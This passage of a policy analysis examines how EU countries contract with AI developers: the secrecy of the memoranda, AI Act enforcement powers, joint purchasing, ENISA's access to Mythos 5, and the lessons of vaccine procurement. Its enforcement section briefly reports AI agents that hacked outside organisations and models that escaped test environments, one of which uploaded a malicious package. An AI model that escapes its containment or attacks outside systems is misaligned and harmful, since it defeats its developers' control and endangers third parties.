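According to Homo Digitalis, the Greek ministry did not answer its request, so it gave no reason for withholding the memorandum. Governments and companies usually justify confidentiality by citing price, trade secrets or security. The price argument has some force, because OpenAI might give Malta a large discount on the basis that other governments cannot see it and demand the same. A developer also has good reason to hide technical details that would help someone get around its filters.

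These reasons justify removing a few lines from a document, but not withholding all of it. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, in a dispute over a Lithuanian waste contract, that a public buyer may not simply accept a supplier's claim that its information is confidential, and that the supplier has to prove it. A supplier would find it hard to prove that an expiry date, a notice period or a promise not to train on pupils' essays is confidential.

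Maltese voters cannot judge whether a second year is worth paying for if the price of the first is secret. A government could reduce this problem by agreeing to publish the total after the first year, when the developer's negotiations with other countries have progressed.

OpenAI accepted publication of its memorandum with the British government, which has been public since July 2025, two months before the company signed the one in Thessaloniki.

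## Should EU countries deal with AI developers separately or through one European framework?

Greece, Malta and Estonia negotiated with OpenAI separately because no EU law required them to negotiate together. EU law governs what developers may sell in Europe and how public bodies must buy it, but national governments decide whether to buy. Whether they should act jointly depends partly on which decisions EU law still leaves to them.

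### Who holds which power?

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely within its internal market. The EU and its member countries share power over that market, but once the EU has legislated on a subject, countries may legislate only where it has left room. The AI Act leaves little room, and its first recital states that countries may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act expressly allows it. For example, Austria could not require a national licence for chatbots or exempt a developer from the act in return for building a data centre there.

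Austria has more freedom as a customer. It can require its ministries to buy only chatbots that delete prompts within 30 days, as long as the requirement relates to the purchase and treats bidders equally. Such a term binds only companies that want the contract, much as GSA's AI clause does in the United States.

Countries also owe the EU a duty of sincere cooperation. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, they must help it carry out its tasks and avoid anything that could jeopardise its objectives. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that Sweden had breached this duty by proposing, on its own, to add a chemical to an international treaty on pollutants while the EU was still working out a common approach. That case concerned a treaty rather than a deal with a company, but a ministry that promised a developer that it would hide safety incidents from the European Commission would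 probably breach the duty too. Buying ChatGPT for schools would hardly do so, even if the Commission preferred a joint purchase.

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act for general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It acts through its AI Office, which has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as a local company's essay-marking tool, and can ask the Commission to act if they suspect that the underlying model breaks the rules.

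Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a developer's own test. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the act did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to manage serious risks would achieve little if it began only at release.

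The answer matters because the incidents were serious. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. If the Commission loses the legal argument, a public buyer could still require its own supplier to report such incidents.

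### Where does national security begin?

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a country withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests, and take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the arms trade. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

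The word "exclusively" limits that exemption. If an army buys a tool for finding tanks in satellite pictures and the tax office later uses it to find undeclared swimming pools, the AI Act applies to the second use. A general-purpose model that is on sale to everyone also stays under the Commission's supervision, even if an army buys it.

A government cannot avoid procurement law merely by citing security. Austria hired one company to print its passports without holding a competition, arguing that the work was too sensitive for anyone else. In 2018 the Court of Justice accepted that passports are a security matter but ruled against Austria, because the government had not shown that a competition with strict confidentiality terms would have been inadequate. An interior ministry would have the same trouble defending a direct award for an office chatbot.

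The division of powers leaves a country with these choices:

| Subject | Can a country settle it alone? |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy a model, and at what price | Yes, under procurement law |
| Permitted uses, termination and exit terms | Yes, within the limits of EU law |
| Military and intelligence uses | Yes, and mostly outside the AI Act |
| Voluntary testing by a national institute | Yes, but a good result does not bind the Commission |
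| A national licence for general-purpose models | Almost certainly not |
| Lighter AI Act duties for a favoured developer | No |
| Fines under the rules for general-purpose models | No, only the Commission can impose them |

### Three ways to organise the deals

EU countries already share one set of rules and one enforcer for the most capable models, so the open question is mainly how to handle purchases and access. They could keep making separate deals under shared EU law, cooperate voluntarily in groups, or let the EU sign for all of them.

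| Question | Separate national deals | Voluntary cooperation | One EU-level contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | A ministry and the supplier | Each ministry, or a lead buyer for the group | The Commission or an EU agency |
| Who can terminate? | Either party, as far as its contract allows | Each buyer for its own orders, and the lead buyer for the shared agreement | The EU signatory; a country only if the contract says so |
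| What if one country leaves? | Nothing changes for the others | The others continue, perhaps at a higher price | It may still owe what it committed to buy |

A binding framework, such as a regulation that set minimum terms for every public AI contract, could be combined with any of the three. It would apply without anyone signing it, and a country could leave it only by leaving the EU.

EU countries can cooperate voluntarily without a new law. The EU procurement directive lets public buyers from different countries award a contract together if they agree on who does what and which country's law applies. A ministry may also buy through another country's central purchasing body.

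The main risk is that the price rises for the remaining countries if one leaves. Suppose five education ministries order 200,000 chatbot licences together. The list price is €100 per licence, but the supplier charges €70 as long as the group buys at least 150,000. If a country with 80,000 licences leaves, the other four fall below the threshold, and their bill for 120,000 licences rises from €8.4 million to €12 million. The group therefore needs to agree on what happens if a country leaves before it signs the contract.

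France and Germany are trying a closer form of cooperation, with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP. They plan AI agents that help civil servants draft documents and help citizens check which benefits or services they are entitled to. According to BMDS, the German digital ministry, a board chaired by ministers from both countries will steer the work. The board is to take the form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that countries can set up for joint digital projects. Such a consortium can sign contracts in its own name, so the contracts need not end if one member withdraws.

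A much larger group of 19 EU countries is subsidising industrial AI through a project worth more than €10 billion, according to *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). Under this kind of scheme, each government normally funds its own companies once the Commission has approved the aid. A country that dropped out would hurt its own companies first, and then any foreign partners that depended on their work.

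### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that by the end of May, some 40 vetted US companies and selected government bodies had access, and British financial institutions had just gained it. Heise Online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model. No EU institution had access, although the model was finding weaknesses in software that European banks and governments use.

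Euro area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access, and 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission about it. Anthropic declined an invitation from Parliament, citing short notice, but held four or five meetings with the Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

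Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a place in Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses. The offer came straight after a meeting with Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA could not start until the EU had set up a secure way of using the model, according to a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Heise Online. The US order of 12 June then barred foreign customers.

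On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes months of intense negotiation over how much ENISA could use the model, and notes that the agency did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's copy. The reports mention no end date, notice period or right to terminate.

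Money was probably not the obstacle. In June, Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though it was unclear whether ENISA would have to pay. At those prices, having Mythos read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of findings would cost $3,750.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models much faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The agency then got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. A joint European request therefore need not be slow. The US order and Anthropic each caused some of the delay with Mythos, though the EU's own security arrangements also took time.

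Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, so The Next Web overstated the problem when it wrote in June that the act had no mechanism to make an American company share its best model with European regulators. But the act covers models on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that Mythos was not on it, since it had given the model mostly to American partners. Evaluations are also meant for checking compliance or investigating risks, and would not entitle ENISA to spend months using Mythos to look for security flaws in European hospitals' software. The EU has to negotiate an agreement to get that kind of access.

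It is also unclear whether the new powers produced the September result, because the Commission has not said and Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the powers took effect.

### A shared laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint attempt to depend less on such negotiations. They and the Commission will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, according to the French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

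The laboratory is to be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, which may include the value of the public computing time, and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

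The project appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the initiative was due to launch in late March. By February the planners had a list of research priorities but had not decided on the funding, location or leader, Bertuzzi reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. If the two are the same project, the launch came eight months late. *Frontier AI initiative*, an assessment by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had praised the ambition but warned that success would depend on practical matters such as how the partners shared resources and how quickly they could make decisions.

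In May, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, started its own €125 million programme for European AI laboratories. The official in charge argued that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Germany can afford to run its own programme and also join a shared European one, but for Luxembourg, a shared programme is probably the only way to take part in research on this scale.

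The laboratory is meant for research, so it will not replace ChatGPT in a Greek school in 2027. A ministry would still need a company to turn any resulting model into a service with support, security and a contract. The founders contribute computing time and money instead of buying a service, so if one left, the laboratory would lose capacity but nobody would lose access to a chatbot.

### What happened when the EU bought vaccines together

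The closest precedent for a single European deal is the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines, which began as voluntary cooperation. In June 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed with AstraZeneca on at least 300 million doses. Other countries feared they would have to wait until these four had been supplied, and within days the Commission took over the negotiations for all 27.

The Commission signed the COVID-19 vaccine contracts on the countries' behalf under an EU emergency regulation. The countries then ordered and paid for the doses, and agreed not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. If a contract included a commitment to buy, a country had five working days to opt out before the Commission signed. Otherwise, it was bound by the contract. Countries could still buy from manufacturers outside the scheme, as Hungary did from Russia and China.

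The European Court of Auditors examined the results in a 2022 report, *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement*. By November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses. By the end of that year, manufacturers had delivered nearly 952 million, and more than 80 percent of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated. Small countries got vaccines at the same time as large ones, which was the main purpose of the scheme.

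The auditors also found serious weaknesses:

- The EU started buying later than Britain and the United States.
- Most of the contracts had no specific terms for supply disruptions, so the Commission had little leverage when deliveries fell far short in early 2021. It had to sue AstraZeneca in Brussels.
- The Commission's president took part in preliminary talks for the largest contract, with Pfizer and BioNTech, without the usual negotiating team. The auditors asked for records of those talks and received none.

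The ban on separate talks was hard to enforce. Germany disclosed in January 2021 that it had signed a memorandum with BioNTech for 30 million extra doses. It was even harder for a country to leave a commitment made on its behalf. Other countries kept their contracts, but Poland refused further Pfizer doses in 2022, citing force majeure, and stayed out when the Commission renegotiated the contract the next year. Pfizer then sued Poland for about €1.3 billion.

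AI models differ from vaccines in ways that weaken the comparison. In 2020, governments could easily have bid against each other because every dose that went to one country was unavailable to the rest, but a developer can sell the same chatbot to Estonia and Portugal at once. A developer or its government can also switch off a model mid-contract, whereas a country keeps the vaccines it has received. A restricted model such as Mythos is much more like a vaccine in 2020, since the supplier rations access and its government has a say in who gets it first.

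### The case for dealing together

A developer loses very little if Malta, with just over half a million people, rejects its terms, but it loses one of the largest markets in the world if the EU, with about 450 million, rejects them. A joint buyer could demand terms that a small ministry would struggle to get, such as six months' notice before a model is withdrawn or no charges while the service is interrupted. It would also know what each country pays.

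American experience supports this argument. As the buyer for the whole federal government, GSA got very low introductory prices and imposed a common AI clause on its suppliers.

Equal access matters most when supply is limited. If Anthropic could choose which European countries received Mythos, it would have good commercial reasons to start with those with the biggest banks and software companies. But a cyberattack on a hospital in Latvia would harm patients as much as one on a hospital in France. Attackers can also move from one country's network to another's, so France has an interest in Latvia's defences.

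Joint negotiation could also protect enforcement. A government that relies on a developer's AI in its schools, or hopes for a data centre, has a reason to ask the Commission to be lenient with that company. Separate deals could give all 27 governments such a reason, and a contract at EU level would reduce the number of those deals. It could also be easier to scrutinise, because EU law gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions, subject to exceptions. That right does not guarantee adequate disclosure. The Commission published its COVID-19 vaccine contracts with heavy redactions, and in 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that it had not given the public wide enough access.

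### The case for dealing separately

A ministry can act quickly on its own. Estonia planned to start its school programme seven months after announcing it. A joint programme would have needed agreement among governments with different school systems, languages and budgets. European governments do not always agree even on principles. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland and the Commission's president joined a September 2026 call for mandatory testing of advanced models, but France did not sign. A joint contract would require governments to settle harder questions, such as who pays.

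Countries also have different needs. A Maltese buyer should test how well a chatbot handles Maltese, but this testing is unlikely to be a priority in a contract for 450 million people. Each country sets its own curriculum, so a single school contract would have to leave most of the important choices open.

Separate deals also let countries try different approaches. Nobody yet knows whether a year of ChatGPT Plus for every adult is a better use of money than a tool for teachers. If Malta tries one and Estonia the other, the rest of Europe can copy whatever works, and a bad choice affects only one country. Other countries can only learn from a deal if they can see its terms and results, so the secrecy around the Greek memorandum weakens the case for separate deals as well as public trust in the memorandum itself.

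Governments have good reason to be careful about sharing security findings. A model that searches a country's tax system for weaknesses produces a list of ways to break into it. The government may not want to send that list to an EU agency, let alone to 26 other governments. The Next Web expected national cybersecurity agencies to want their own access to Mythos. A joint agreement would have to settle who sees which findings.

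Under a joint contract, a dispute between the Commission and a developer could also stop every participating ministry from using the developer's models, including ministries that have no dispute with it. Something similar happened in the United States when President Trump fell out with Anthropic and one order stopped every federal agency from using Claude. With separate contracts, some countries would probably have chosen another supplier already.

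The Commission would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be asking a company for a discount while deciding whether to fine it. It came close to this position in 2026, when it negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos during the summer and the EU was investigating the company by October. The AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people, according to The Next Web, so the Commission may depend on a developer's goodwill more than one would expect from its legal powers. Giving the purchasing role to a separate body would reduce the problem, though developers would still know that both bodies answered to Brussels.

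### Common terms, separate contracts

The argument that EU countries would bargain better together is convincing for restricted models, because access is scarce, small countries have little to offer, and the US government may have to approve the recipients. The EU should negotiate that access once, through ENISA, with a right for national agencies to use the model on their own systems and keep the findings. A single country can get access sooner, as Britain did, but Britain had a well-staffed testing institute and an existing partnership with Anthropic, and few EU countries have either.

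The case for a single EU contract is weak for ordinary chatbots. Several suppliers compete, the products change every few months, and a ministry can leave a bad deal more easily if it signed the deal itself. Small countries mainly need better information and contract drafting. Common minimum terms on data, model changes, exit and publication would give them much of the benefit of a joint purchase without tying them to one supplier. Countries that want a volume discount could still buy in groups.

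Two pending laws could include some of those terms. One is the procurement regulation that the Commission proposed in September 2026. Buyers from different countries could use it to run a joint competition under nearly the same rules, but national contract law would still decide most questions about damages and default.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act concerns the infrastructure that models run on. In its 2025 plans for the act, the Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make secure European clouds available for highly critical uses. The act is still a proposal, so a ministry signing a contract now cannot rely on it. Strict rules on European hosting could also reduce the choice of models if American developers decided not to offer their best ones on those terms.

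Whatever the legislators decide, a group of buyers can set its own rules for members that leave. The five education ministries in the earlier example could require a departing country to give six months' notice, and require the supplier to keep the €70 price for the others until the end of the contract year. If the country with 80,000 licences left at the start of a year, the price guarantee would save the remaining four €3.6 million.
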